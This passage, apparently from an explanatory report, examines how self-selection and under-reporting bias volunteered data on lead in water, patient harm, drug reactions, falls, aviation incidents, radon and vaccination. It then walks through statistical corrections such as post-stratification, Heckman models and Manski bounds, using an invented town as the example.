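Homes with new service lines are still worth sampling because some lead stays behind. Rockey and colleagues tested 17 Flint homes before and after the city replaced their service lines. Water from the main had less lead within two weeks, but water that had stood in the homes' plumbing showed no significant change after five weeks. In the one home they followed for longer, the lead in the first 12 litres fell from 32.9 to 3.0 micrograms after 11 months.

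EPA compared total lead before and after replacement in 11 homes. It fell by 22% to 98%, though the corrosion treatment was also improving and must have caused some of the drop.

A sample of only homes with lead pipes can also miss severe contamination elsewhere. The highest reading in Virginia Tech's August 2015 tests, 1,051 µg/L, came from a home whose service line was neither lead nor galvanized iron. The lead in its water came from solder and brass. Roy and Edwards estimate that even after Flint has removed every lead and galvanized line, such sources and old deposits in the pipes will still release 16% to 28% as much lead as the whole system did in 2013.

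### Pittsburgh's customer-requested samples

Volunteers' samples in Pittsburgh had lower lead readings than the official samples. The city's water exceeded the federal limit in 2016, and the utility then offered free tests to any customer who asked. *Assessment of Lead in Drinking Water from Multiple Drinking Water Sampling Programs* (Vijayashanthar, Small and VanBriesen, 2022) compared 14,324 samples from these tests with 1,275 compliance samples from homes that the utility had chosen for their lead pipes or solder. The table shows the 90th percentile for each year, in µg/L.

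| Year | Compliance samples | Customer-requested samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| 2017 | 17.0 | 9.0 |
| 2018 | 15.4 | 11.0 |
| 2019 | 12.8 | 7.6 |
| 2020 | 5.1 | 4.2 |

In 2018 the two programmes' results moved in opposite directions, as Flint's had. Vijayashanthar and colleagues suggest that residents of different kinds of homes asked for tests in different years. For example, people who knew they had lead pipes may have asked early.

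They also simulated what would have happened if the utility had judged its compliance from the customers' results. They fitted a model to the results from before April 2019, when the utility began adding orthophosphate, and used it to draw 10,000 random sets of 150 homes. Fewer than 1% of the sets had a 90th percentile above 15 µg/L, although the utility was failing the federal test in most of those years. The data included dangerous homes, but too few to affect the result. The model put about 5% of the customers' homes in a group whose 90th percentile was 17.9 µg/L, almost the same as in the compliance samples.

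Pittsburgh's compliance programme samples high-risk homes on purpose, so it should give higher readings than even a perfect random sample of all homes. Lower readings from volunteers therefore don't show that they understated the lead in the city as a whole. Some of the programme's homes were poor choices, since in most years between 22% and 40% of its samples had too little lead to report.

Vijayashanthar and colleagues suggest two reasons why volunteers had the higher readings in Flint. The first is that Flint's official samples came from the wrong homes and followed a faulty procedure. The second is that Flint had no corrosion treatment in 2014 and 2015, while Pittsburgh's was inadequate. Both reasons fit the official tests during the crisis, but neither explains the sentinel results of 2016, when the water contained orthophosphate again and the state had trained the residents.

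Pittsburgh's volunteer samples may even have overstated the citywide lead level. A larger share of homes requested tests in postcode areas where more of the samples contained detectable lead, perhaps because people had heard about their neighbours' results. If individual homes with more lead in their water were also more likely to request a test, the 14,324 samples overstate the level in the average Pittsburgh home but still understate it in homes with lead pipes.

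## How far do volunteered reports miss the true amount of harm?

Flint residents who sent in water got a lead reading whether or not the water was clean, so the average of the volunteered readings could be too high or too low. But patients whom a drug has not harmed have nothing to report, and counting the reports treats every patient who doesn't report as unharmed.

For volunteered measurements, the error is the covariance divided by the share of people who took part, and it can have either sign. For reports of harm, the analyst divides by the whole population, N. Let Y be 1 for a person who was harmed and 0 for anyone else, let R be 1 for a person who reports, and let F be the number of false or duplicate reports. Then

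reported rate − true rate = F/N − E[(1 − R)Y]

The last term is the share of the population who were harmed and didn't report it. It can't be negative, so the reported rate is too low unless false or duplicate reports make up the difference.

Suppose a hospital harms 100 of its 1,000 patients. Ten of those 100 report the harm, and two other patients file reports that wrongly blame the hospital for an illness. The reported rate is 1.2%, while the true rate is 10%. Ten of the 12 people who filed reports were harmed, so an analyst who treated them as a representative sample of patients would overestimate the rate at 83%.

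Measuring the shortfall requires counting the harm without relying on the reports. Researchers have done this for hospitals, medicines and nursing homes.

### Hospital incident reports

In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) compared staff reports with patients' medical records at three large US hospitals known for their safety programmes. They randomly selected 795 adult patients admitted in October 2004. Four trained reviewers searched each record for "triggers", such as an abnormal laboratory result or a dose of an antidote, and checked for harm wherever they found one. Two physicians then reviewed the findings.

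The record review found 354 harmful events. An automated screen of the hospitals' discharge codes found 35, and their voluntary reporting systems found 4, or 1% of the 393 total.

These three counts add up to 393, as if no two methods had found the same event. That is hard to believe, because in a fuller check at one hospital the record review identified 94.9% of the harmed patients, so it should also have found most of the events that staff reported. Classen and colleagues may have credited each event to only one method, in which case staff could have reported more than 4. But in the fuller check, the voluntary system identified none of the harmed patients, and this result shouldn't depend on how they credited the events.

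All the authors had ties to the institute that developed the record-review method, and the institute paid for part of the study. But the reviewers could find only harm that someone had written down, so the true number of events was probably higher than 393.

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) later made a similar comparison that was not limited to leading hospitals. For *Adverse Events in Hospitals*, reviewers examined the records of 770 Medicare patients, a nationally representative sample of those discharged in October 2018, and found 299 harmful events. HHS OIG then asked the hospitals whether they had captured each event in their own systems. The hospitals answered for 266 events and had captured 94 of them, or 35%, according to *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025).

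According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals missed 49% of the events, and the inspector general couldn't tell whether hospitals had captured another 16%. The share captured was therefore between 35% and 51%. The title of the main report, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, could wrongly suggest that hospitals were known to have captured the other half.

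The 35% figure overestimates what volunteered reports catch, because hospitals flagged most of the 94 events by reviewing records or monitoring patients in real time, as Fierce Healthcare also reports. Hospitals were no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm. For 46% of the missed events, staff had not considered what happened to be harm.

Hospitals reported at least 12 of the 266 events (4.5%) to outside bodies, though HHS OIG could not count confidential reports to patient safety organisations. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events. Hospitals reported 5 of these and voluntarily reported 7 others. Two events that hospitals failed to report to a state as required had contributed to a patient's death. In one of these cases, the patient's intestinal tissue was dying, and HHS OIG's physicians blamed a five-day delay before surgery.

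### Drug side effects

Many countries have an official scheme for reporting suspected side effects of medicines. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) gathered 37 studies from 12 countries in which investigators looked intensively for side effects, then checked how many had been reported to the scheme. In the median study, 94% had not been reported, and the middle half of the results ranged from 82% to 98%.

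Scaling up the reports to correct for this gives very different totals depending on the share of side effects assumed missing. Each report stands for about 17 side effects if 94% are missing, fewer than 6 if 82% are missing, and 50 if 98% are missing. A hundred reports could therefore mean 560 side effects or 5,000, and this range leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

In five studies of general practice, doctors did not report a median of 80% of serious reactions, compared with 95% of all reactions. In five hospital studies, the figure for serious reactions was still 95%.

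Sometimes there are more reports than known cases. *Comparison of hospital episodes with 'drug-induced' disorders and spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions* (Barrow, Waller and Wise, 2006) set reports to the UK's Yellow Card scheme from 1996 to 2000 against hospital records of the same 20 types of reaction. Depending on the reaction, the number of reports ranged from 0% to 130% of recorded admissions, and from 7% to 168% for reactions that ended in death.

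Duplicate reports or mistaken suspicions could push the ratio above 100%. So could cases missing from the hospital records, which included a reaction only if a doctor had diagnosed it and recorded it as drug-induced. Because the independent count is incomplete, even a ratio of 100% doesn't show that every case was reported.

### When low figures reward silence

US nursing homes must report residents' falls, and the government publishes each home's rate of falls with major injury on a website called Care Compare, which gives homes a reason not to report them. The inspector general checked the homes' reports against hospital bills, which the homes do not write. The study identified 42,864 falls with major injury and a hospital stay between July 2022 and June 2023, according to a set of webinar slides about it (LTCCC, 2026).

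Nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls with major injury, or more than 18,000 falls, according to HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury*. Home health agencies, which care for patients in their own homes, failed to report over half of falls, according to HHS OIG's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls*. These reports were compulsory, so a legal duty to report doesn't remove the bias.

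The nursing homes with the lowest published fall rates were also the least likely to report a fall. Suppose one home has 10 serious falls and reports 9, while another of the same size has 15 and reports 3. A family that chooses by the published figures will pick the second home, where residents fall more often. In this case, under-reporting makes every home look safer than it is and also makes their ranking unreliable.

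### Aviation safety reports

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 to take reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and others who see something unsafe. It receives about 100,000 reports a year, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article by the US pilots' association AOPA. The Federal Aviation Administration, which pays for the system, warns that the data "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends" and recommends using them to identify hazards that deserve further study.

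Volunteered reports can give a distorted picture of harm partly because some people have more incentive to report than others. The FAA gives limited immunity from enforcement to people who report an incident within 10 days. A pilot who has strayed into restricted airspace therefore has a strong motive to file a report, while one who notices a badly lit taxiway gains nothing personally. As a result, rule-breaking may make up a larger share of reports than of all incidents, even if most of it goes unreported.

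NASA doesn't normally investigate the reports, so factual errors remain too. Flight recorders show that even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence.

NASA also surveyed pilots directly about safety incidents, through the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service. Reviewers concluded that this survey should not be used to measure rates or trends either, even though asking pilots directly should avoid the problem of who decides to file a report (Wood, 2009, *Safety survey yields unreliable data*).

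One weakness of the survey was that it relied on pilots' memories. The National Academies review describes a question about landing while another aircraft was on the same runway. Pilots reported 928 such landings in total, but about 20 pilots accounted for 497 of them. One pilot reported 100, another reported 80, and fourteen reported exactly 10. People tend to give round numbers when they can't remember, and a single pilot who misremembered could have changed the total by more than a tenth.

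### Home radon tests

Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into buildings and can cause lung cancer. Homeowners can measure it with a cheap kit, and laboratories and state agencies collect large numbers of the results. These volunteered measurements include homes with little radon as well as homes with a lot.

Self-selection could bias the average from volunteered radon tests in either direction. People are more likely to test if a neighbour has found radon, which raises the average. Tenants and poorer owners may test less often, which could raise or lower the average depending on the radon levels in their homes. Many other people test because they are buying a house. They usually have no particular reason to suspect radon, so their results may be closer to those of a random sample.

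Tests made after a repair add another error. Suppose 100 owners test their homes and 20 find radon above the limit. Fifteen of them install a fan that draws the gas out from under the floor, test again and pass. The laboratory now has 115 results, of which 20, or 17.4%, are above the limit. That matches neither the 20% of homes above the limit before the repairs nor the 5% above it now. Keeping only the first result from each home would give the original rate, and keeping only the latest would give the residual risk in these 100 homes. Either method requires knowing which results came from the same home.

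Around 1990, EPA surveyed a random sample of US homes and estimated that about 6% had radon above its action level of 4 picocuries per litre of air. The survey measured radon over a whole year throughout the lived-in parts of each home, whereas a typical test kit runs for a few days on the lowest lived-in floor, where there is usually more radon. A much higher share of volunteered tests could therefore be above 4 even if the volunteers' homes were typical. To isolate the effect of self-selection, researchers would have to give the same short test to a random set of homes in the same area and season.

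### How 250,000 answers can be worth fewer than ten

Meng's three-term formula for the error of an average also shows how little a large volunteered sample can be worth. In symbols, it is

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

where ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and the quantity measured, f the fraction sampled and σ the standard deviation. A small random sample of m people has a typical squared error of σ²/m. The effective sample size is the m that makes the two squared errors equal:

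effective sample size = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²) = σ² / error²

Bradley and colleagues applied this to US surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in spring 2021. A survey of Facebook users had about 250,000 responses a week, and in May it overstated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points compared with official records. For a yes-or-no question, σ is at most 0.5, so the effective sample size was at most

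0.5² / 0.17² = 0.25 / 0.0289 ≈ 9

The other form of the formula gives the same result. The country has about 255 million adults, so f is roughly 0.00098, and an error of 17 points implies a ρ of about 0.011. That was enough to make 250,000 answers about as accurate as 9 from people chosen at random.

| Survey | Responses | Error (points) | Margin for a random sample of that size (points) | Effective sample size |
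|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook users, weekly | 250,000 | +17 | ±0.2 | At most 9 |
| US Census Bureau's Household Pulse, every two weeks | 75,000 | +14 | ±0.4 | At most 13 |

The official records also had errors. If they were off by 5%, the Facebook survey's error could have been 14 to 20 points, which would put its effective sample size at no more than 6 to 13. A third survey, by Axios and Ipsos, recruited its panel from randomly chosen addresses. It had only about 1,000 responses a week, but its estimates stayed close to the official figures.

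Most people invited to take part in the two large surveys did not respond. Vaccinated people were more likely to respond, so an official who relied on the surveys would have underestimated the share of adults who were still unvaccinated.

Effective sample size applies to averages and percentages, not to counts of harm reports. 100,000 aviation reports a year are of little use for estimating the number of incidents, because nobody knows what share of incidents they represent. More reports can still help people discover unknown kinds of harm.

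### When reporting changes but safety does not

The number of genuine reports is the number of harmful events multiplied by the share that people report. If both change,

reports after / reports before = (events after / events before) × (share reported after / share reported before)

Suppose a product harms 1,000 people a month and 6% of them report it, producing 60 reports. The manufacturer announces a repair that prevents only a tenth of the harm. Customers believe the problem is solved, and the share who report falls to 3%. The manufacturer then gets 27 reports a month from 900 harmed people. Reports have fallen by 55%, and the manufacturer could easily attribute the entire drop to the repair.

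Publicity can increase the number of reports even when harm has not increased. When only a small share of side effects is reported, a small change in that share makes a large difference to the count. If the share reported rose from 6% to 12%, the number of reports would double with no more patients harmed.

US hospitals may have recorded more harm to patients even though the true rate hardly changed. The inspector general found that care had harmed 27% of hospitalised Medicare patients in a study published in 2010, and 25% in October 2018. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, from HHS OIG, found that hospitals captured 14% of harmful events, and the later figure was at least 35%. With the same number of events, that change would raise a hospital's own count at least 2.5-fold, which a manager who looked only at the count could mistake for a sharp rise in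 harm. Part of the increase in the share captured came from a change in what was measured, because the earlier figure covered only incident reporting systems and the later one included other ways of finding harm.

The only sure way to separate the two effects is to repeat an independent count, as the inspector general did with medical records. Some deaths in the hospital study went unreported, so analysts who instead look at the most serious events can't assume that people always report them.

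### Why people report or stay silent

In 1976 the British physician Bill Inman listed what he called the "seven deadly sins" that keep doctors from reporting side effects. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) uses an expanded version of his list to sort the reasons given in 65 studies from 36 countries. Ignorance (such as the belief that only serious reactions need reporting) appeared in 86% of the studies, lethargy (which includes lack of time) in 85%, and fear of a lawsuit in 29%.

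The percentages above are shares of studies. Among the professionals surveyed, an average of 38% gave a reason classed as ignorance, and 33% gave one classed as lethargy. The surveys also have a selection problem. Response rates were as low as 16%, and none of the 65 studies described the people who didn't respond. Someone too busy to report a side effect may also be too busy to fill in a questionnaire about it, so the surveys could understate lethargy.

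The table gives the direction in which each motive pushes an estimate if nothing else offsets it.

| Motive | Example | Effect on the estimate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Not recognising the harm | Hospital staff regard an infection as a normal complication | Too low |
| Lack of time or interest | A doctor means to report a side effect and forgets | Too low |
| Fear of blame or a lawsuit | A surgeon does not report a mistake | Too low, especially for preventable harm |
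| Protecting a public rating | A nursing home leaves out a fall | Too low, and the worst places can look the best |
| Belief that the problem is fixed | Customers stop complaining after a repair | Too low, and the repair looks better than it is |
| Immunity for those who report | A pilot reports having broken a rule | Too high for the share of incidents that involve broken rules; the total can still be too low |
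| Money or a grievance | A customer files the same claim twice | Too high if false and duplicate reports outnumber the missing ones |
| Suspicion of a hazard | A homeowner tests for radon after a neighbour finds it | Too high for the average home, if the suspicion is well founded |
| Worry after a high reading | A Flint resident tests the water again | Too high if analysts count every test |
| Wanting proof that a repair worked | A homeowner tests again after installing a radon fan | Too low for homes in general, because repaired homes count more often |
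| Avoiding bad news | An owner who expects a high reading does not test before selling | Too low |

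## Which statistical corrections work, and what does each assume?

Knowing why people volunteer can show whether an estimate from their data is too high or too low, but not by how much. To correct the estimate, an analyst needs outside information about the people who didn't volunteer or an assumption about why they didn't.

We can compare the methods using an invented town with 10,000 homes. Lead pipes serve 3,000 of the homes, and 20% of those have hazardous water. The other 7,000 have no lead pipes, and 2% of those have hazardous water. The town therefore has 600 + 140 = 740 homes with hazardous water, a true rate of 7.4%.

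Two thousand households volunteer to test their water, but only 200 of them have lead pipes. If the volunteers are typical of homes with the same kind of pipe, 40 of the 200 homes with lead pipes and 36 of the other 1,800 are hazardous. The raw rate is 76 in 2,000, or 3.8%, about half the true rate.

### Post-stratification

Post-stratification means estimating the rate within groups and averaging the results by each group's true share of the population. If group g contains N_g of the N homes and its volunteers have an average of ȳ_g, then

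estimate = Σ (N_g / N) × ȳ_g

The analyst divides the volunteers by pipe material, finds 20% hazardous in one group and 2% in the other, and takes each group's share from the town's records:

0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 2% = 7.4%

As with the sites near the old smelter, this works because the data are missing at random within each group.

Now suppose that hazardous homes volunteer half as often as other homes with the same kind of pipe, perhaps because the owners fear bad news. The town still gets 200 volunteers with lead pipes and 1,800 without, but on average only about 22 of the 200 (11.1%) and 18 of the 1,800 (1.0%) are hazardous. The raw rate is 2.0%, and post-stratification gives

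0.3 × 11.1% + 0.7 × 1.0% ≈ 4.0%

This estimate is twice the raw rate but still far below the true rate of 7.4%, which lies outside the 95% confidence interval of about 2.7% to 5.4%. The rest of this section uses the same survey, with 40 hazardous homes among 2,000 volunteers, unless otherwise noted.

Post-stratification can also fail because the records are wrong. If the records listed 4,000 homes with lead pipes instead of 3,000, the calculation with typical volunteers would give 9.2%. If nobody with lead pipes volunteered, the analyst would have no rate to use for those 3,000 homes. Grouping homes by something unrelated to hazard, such as the side of the street, would not change the estimate. In Flint, adjusting for housing records narrowed but did not close the gap between the official and volunteer samples.

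### Multilevel regression and post-stratification

Dividing homes into more similar groups soon leaves too few volunteers in each. Two kinds of pipe, five construction periods, nine wards and three income levels make 270 groups, with an average of about seven volunteers each, and some groups will have none.

In multilevel regression and post-stratification, the analyst fits one statistical model to all the groups, uses it to predict the rate in each group, and then averages the predictions, weighting each by the group's true size. This allows the analyst to use more characteristics, and more combinations of them, than standard weighting does (*Making Online Polls More Accurate*, 2025).

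The model pulls the rate in a small group towards the rate that similar groups would suggest. In a simplified form,

group estimate = (n × rate in the group + k × predicted rate) / (n + k)

where n is the number of volunteers in the group and k is larger when groups tend to resemble one another. Suppose 2 of 4 volunteers in a group are hazardous, similar groups suggest 20%, and k is 16. The estimate is then 26% instead of 50%. With 200 hazardous homes among 400 volunteers it would be 49%, because a large group needs little help from the others.

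The predictions depend on how well the model describes the differences between groups. In *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors*, Gao, Kennedy and colleagues (2019) warn that the estimates can be biased if the population has a structure that the model does not capture. For example, a model in which risk rises steadily with a house's age would miss Flint's wartime peak in lead service lines.

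Gao and colleagues proposed building such structure into the model's starting assumptions, for example that neighbouring age groups have similar rates. This reduced bias and random error in simulations and on unrepresentative US survey data. The method does not help if people in hazardous homes are less likely to volunteer within every group. In the invented town, a multilevel model that fitted the volunteers perfectly would still give 4.0%.

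### Inverse-probability weighting

An analyst can instead correct each home's chance of being in the data. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, showed how to do this when the chances are known but unequal. If home k has the value y_k and a selection probability of π_k, the formula, which *Improved Horvitz-Thompson estimator in survey sampling* also gives, is

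estimated total = Σ y_k / π_k

where the sum covers the sampled homes. A home with a 1 in 15 chance of selection counts as 15 homes, itself and 14 like it that the sample missed.

Nobody sets the probabilities when people volunteer, so the analyst has to estimate them. In the town, 200 of 3,000 homes with lead pipes volunteered, so each counts as 15. Of the 7,000 others, 1,800 volunteered, so each counts as about 3.9. The estimated number of hazardous homes is

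22.2 × 15 + 18.2 × 3.89 ≈ 404

or 4.0% of the town, which matches post-stratification because both calculations use the same information. Weighting becomes more useful when the analyst has many characteristics, such as property value and distance from a collection point, and can use them all to predict who volunteers. This requires records of the homes that did not volunteer too.

The correct weight for a hazardous home with lead pipes is 27, not 15, because such homes had only a 1 in 27 chance of volunteering. With the correct weights, the estimate would be 740. But to calculate them, the analyst would need to know how hazard affects volunteering, which is unknown. The probabilities can also change during sampling, as in fuzzing with adaptive bias, which makes a single fixed set of weights wrong.

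Very small probabilities make the estimate unstable. If only 10 homes with lead pipes had volunteered, each would count as 300, and every hazardous one among them would add 3 percentage points to the town's rate. Analysts often cap the largest weights, which reduces the random error but brings back some of the bias.

### Doubly robust estimates

A doubly robust estimate combines a model that predicts hazard with weights based on who volunteers. It is correct in large samples if either part is right. The analyst predicts the hazard in every home, then uses the weighted errors among the volunteers to correct the total:

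estimated total = Σ (predicted value, all homes) + Σ (actual − predicted value) / π (volunteers only)

In the earlier example where volunteers are typical of their group, 40 of the 200 volunteers' homes with lead pipes are hazardous, as are 36 of the rest. Suppose the analyst's model wrongly predicts that 10% of homes with lead pipes are hazardous. It then predicts 300 + 140 = 440 hazardous homes in the town. But it predicts only 20 hazardous homes among the 200 volunteers' homes with lead pipes, which is 20 too few. Each of these homes has a weight of 15, so the correction adds 20 × 15 = 300 and raises the estimate to 740.

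If the predictions are right but the analyst gives every volunteer a weight of 5, the prediction errors add up to zero and the answer is again 740. If both the predictions and the weights are wrong in these ways, the answer is 440 + 20 × 5 = 540, or 5.4%.

When people in hazardous homes are less likely to volunteer, both parts of the doubly robust estimate are wrong. A model fitted to the volunteers predicts their rates exactly, at 11.1% and 1.0%, so there are no errors among them to correct, and the estimate is again 4.0%. *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2020) compares doubly robust estimates with another combination, which uses each person's estimated chance of inclusion as a predictor in the multilevel model. That also uses only recorded characteristics, so neither combination corrects for people who decline to volunteer for reasons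 the records don't contain.

### Heckman's selection model

*Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1979) offers a correction for selection that depends on unrecorded causes of the outcome. Heckman applied it to women's work and wages. A survey records wages only for women who have jobs, and women who would earn little may be less likely to take one.

Applied to water, the model has two equations. X and Z stand for recorded characteristics of a home, and ε and v for everything the records leave out:

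lead level = Xβ + ε

a household volunteers if Zα + v > 0

If ε and v are correlated, volunteers differ from other households even after the analyst allows for X. Heckman showed that their expected lead level is then

Xβ + c × λ(Zα)

where c is the covariance of ε and v, with v scaled to have a variance of 1. The function λ is the height of the normal curve at Zα divided by the area to its left. It is large for households that were unlikely to volunteer and close to zero for those almost certain to.

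The analyst first uses records of all homes to fit a model of who volunteers, then calculates λ for each volunteer. Finally, the analyst runs an ordinary regression of the volunteers' lead levels on X and λ. The coefficient on λ estimates c, and the other coefficients describe all homes, not just the volunteers'.

The method works best with a variable that affects whether people volunteer but has no effect on the hazard. Suppose a city sends a reminder letter to half its homes, chosen at random. Without the letter 20% of households volunteer, and their water averages 6 µg/L of lead. With it 40% volunteer, and the average is 7 µg/L. The letter can't have changed the water, so the households that needed a reminder must have had more lead. At these rates of volunteering λ is 1.400 and 0.966, so with μ for the average across all homes,

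6 = μ + 1.400c and 7 = μ + 0.966c

which gives c ≈ −2.3 and μ ≈ 9.2 µg/L. The volunteers' own average was 6.7.

Most of that increase comes from assuming a normal distribution. If willingness to volunteer followed a uniform distribution, the average would rise in a straight line with the share of households volunteering, from 6 at 20% to 7 at 40% and 10 at 100%. We can't tell from the data which distribution is right, because 60% of households didn't volunteer even with a letter.

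Without a variable like the letter, the analyst depends even more on the assumed shape. Winship and Mare (1992), in *Models for Sample Selection Bias*, note that if the same variables appear in both equations, only the curve of λ separates the effect of selection from the effect of X, and researchers can seldom justify that curve. They also describe research on a simpler model with the same normality assumption. When the assumption was wrong, the bias in an estimated average was minimal if 75% of the sample was complete, but substantial in almost all cases if less than 50% was complete (in the invented town, only 20% of homes volunteered).

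### Heckman's model in HIV surveys

National health surveys ask people to take an HIV test, and some refuse. McGovern, Bärnighausen and colleagues (2015), in *Using interviewer random effects to remove selection bias from HIV prevalence estimates*, note that people who know or suspect they are HIV positive appear less likely to take part. Estimating the missing results from recorded characteristics would then give too low a figure, as it does in the invented town. McGovern and colleagues use the interviewer's identity as the example above uses the reminder letter. Some interviewers persuade more people than others, and which interviewer a person gets probably has nothing to do with whether that person is infected. This assumption would fail if, say, the most persuasive interviewers worked in the districts with the most HIV.

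The corrections can be very large. In *Validation, Replication, and Sensitivity Testing of Heckman-Type Selection Models*, Clark and Houle (2014) reanalysed Zambia's 2007 survey, in which 12.3% of the men tested were HIV positive. The Heckman-type model raised this to 20.1%, close to the 21% that an earlier team had found with the same method. The match between the two estimates shows that other researchers can reproduce the calculation, but not that a fifth of Zambian men had HIV. For men in Swaziland, the measured rate was 19.7%, which one version of the model raised to 26.6% and another to 23.9%.

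Lesotho's two surveys offer a partial check because the response rate rose between 2004 and 2009, from 82% to 94% among women and from 71% to 88% among men. The measured HIV rate hardly changed. Clark and Houle infer that refusals had caused little bias in the earlier survey, which is reasonable if the true rate was also steady over those five years. The model's correction to the 2004 figures was also small, which is consistent with their inference.

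But the model made a larger correction in 2009, when fewer people were missing, raising the HIV rate among women from 26.7% to 29.5%. If 94% of women took part, about 73% of the missing 6% would have to be HIV positive to produce that increase. (This is approximate, because the two figures use different survey weights.) That rate is hard to believe, and Clark and Houle report that having few refusals made the model difficult to fit.

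### Declustering for maps

Inspectors who map contamination often take many samples close together where they expect to find it. Declustering gives crowded samples less weight. The simplest way is to divide the site into equal cells, average the readings in each cell, then average the cells.

Take the site from the start, where a pile with 1,000 parts per million of lead covers a quarter of the ground and the rest contains 50. If inspectors take 17 samples from the pile and one from each of the other quarters, the raw average is 857.5. Averaging the quarters gives

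(1,000 + 50 + 50 + 50) / 4 = 287.5

which is the true figure. Declustering is therefore post-stratification with patches of ground as the groups. It assumes that the samples in each cell are typical of that cell, and it can't fill a cell that has no samples.

Cell size also matters. A single cell that covers the whole site gives the raw average, and so do cells so small that each contains at most one sample, if the analyst skips the empty ones.

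### Models of preferential sampling

In preferential sampling, the choice of locations depends on the hazard itself, even after the analyst allows for known characteristics. Diggle, Menezes and Su (2009), in *Geostatistical Inference Under Preferential Sampling*, proposed a model for it. Let S(x) be the amount by which the hazard at location x differs from the average. The density of samples at x is

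exp(α + βS(x))

If β is zero, where inspectors sample does not depend on the hazard. If β is positive, they sample more heavily where the hazard is greater, and if it is negative, they sample less there.

Diggle and colleagues simulated maps on which the hazard was known everywhere, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of about 1.2. They took 100 samples from each map and predicted the hazard at a point near the centre using kriging, a standard method that estimates the value at an untested place mainly from nearby readings. With β = 2, a place one standard deviation above the average was about 12 times as likely to be sampled as an average place. The table gives 95% intervals from 500 simulations.

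| How the locations were chosen | Average error | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.01 to 0.06 | 0.35 to 0.42 |
| In clusters unrelated to the hazard | −0.05 to 0.10 | 0.76 to 0.92 |
| In clusters where the hazard was high | 0.95 to 1.15 | 1.39 to 1.62 |

Clustering by itself made the predictions less precise but did not bias them. The bias appeared only when the clusters followed the hazard.

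Preferential sampling can also make estimates too low. *Heavy metal monitoring in Galicia* describes two surveys, in 1997 and 2000, that measured lead in moss in northern Spain. When Diggle and colleagues fitted their model to the 1997 survey, β was about −2.2, so a place one standard deviation above the average was less than half as likely to be sampled as an average one. In simulations with those values, kriging underestimated the hazard by about 0.3 standard deviations. Allowing for preferential sampling materially changed their results for Galicia.

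The model uses the sampling locations as evidence of contamination levels. If β is negative, a gap in the map suggests high contamination. This helps if inspectors avoided the place because it was contaminated, but if they avoided it because of a locked gate, the model will predict contamination that isn't there. Fitting the model is also difficult. Most methods replace the continuous map with a grid, and *Exact Bayesian Inference for Geostatistical Models under Preferential Sampling* (2022) warns that such approximations affect the results.

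An analyst who only wants to know how hazard changes with known characteristics, such as distance from a smelter, may not need the full model. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On Ignorability of Preferential Sampling in Geostatistics*, proved that ordinary regression still estimates these changes correctly under a more general version of Diggle's assumptions. Only the intercept, which sets the overall level, is wrong. In a very large region, it is off by the covariance between the hazard and the logarithm of the sampling density. In Diggle's first simulation, that covariance is 2 × 1.5 = 3, so the average reading would be 7 instead of 4.

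Unfortunately, people assessing residual risk usually want to know the overall level. Lu and colleagues show how to estimate the shift by checking whether samples with close neighbours have higher readings than the average sample. Their method doesn't require specifying how the hazard affects sampling, but it assumes that the hazard and the logarithm of the sampling density both vary according to normal distributions. A cleaned site with a few extreme hot spots would not fit that assumption. Their proof also applies to regions that grow without limit, so it offers less assurance about one small site.

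### Manski's bounds

The economist Charles Manski took a different approach, which is to calculate the lowest and highest values that the data allow. If a fraction f of homes is tested and a share r of those is hazardous, then

f × r ≤ true rate ≤ f × r + (1 − f)

The lower limit assumes that all untested homes are safe, and the upper limit assumes that all are hazardous. In the town, f is 0.2 and r is 2.0%, so the true rate lies between 0.4% and 80.4%. The range is correct but almost useless, because it is always as wide as the untested share.

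Bounds are narrower when fewer people are missing. In Lesotho's 2009 survey of women, in which 94% took part, they run from about 25% to 31%. The Heckman estimate of 29.5% is possible but near the top of that range.

Adding a weak assumption can narrow the range a lot. Suppose the analyst assumes that untested homes are at least as likely to be hazardous as tested homes with the same kind of pipe, and at most three times as likely. The true rate is then between 4.0% and 11.3%. A reader who would accept a limit of five times but not three can redo the calculation, which is harder with an assumption about the shape of a curve. Random error widens all these ranges a little.

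### How strong would selection have to be?

Sensitivity analysis starts from the decision that depends on the estimate. Suppose the town must replace its pipes faster if more than 5% of homes are hazardous. The corrected estimate is 4.0%, so the analyst calculates how low the volunteering rate among hazardous homes would have to be, relative to other homes, for the true rate to exceed 5%.

Let k be the chance that a hazardous home volunteers, divided by the chance for a safe home with the same kind of pipe. If a share q of a group's volunteers is hazardous, the true rate in the group is

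q / (q + k(1 − q))

The analyst applies this to each group and averages the results by the groups' true shares.

| Willingness of hazardous homes compared with safe ones (k) | Estimated rate in the town |
|---|---|
| Twice as likely to volunteer | 2.1% |
| Equally likely | 4.0% |
| Three-quarters as likely | 5.2% |
| Half as likely | 7.4% |
| A quarter as likely | 12.7% |

The estimate passes the 5% limit when k falls to about 0.79, meaning that owners of hazardous homes are about 21% less likely to volunteer than other owners. Few people would be confident enough about the owners' motives to rule that out, so the survey doesn't support a decision to carry on as before. If the limit were 10%, the estimate would pass it only if owners of hazardous homes were about a third as likely to volunteer, and the town would have a better case for carrying on.

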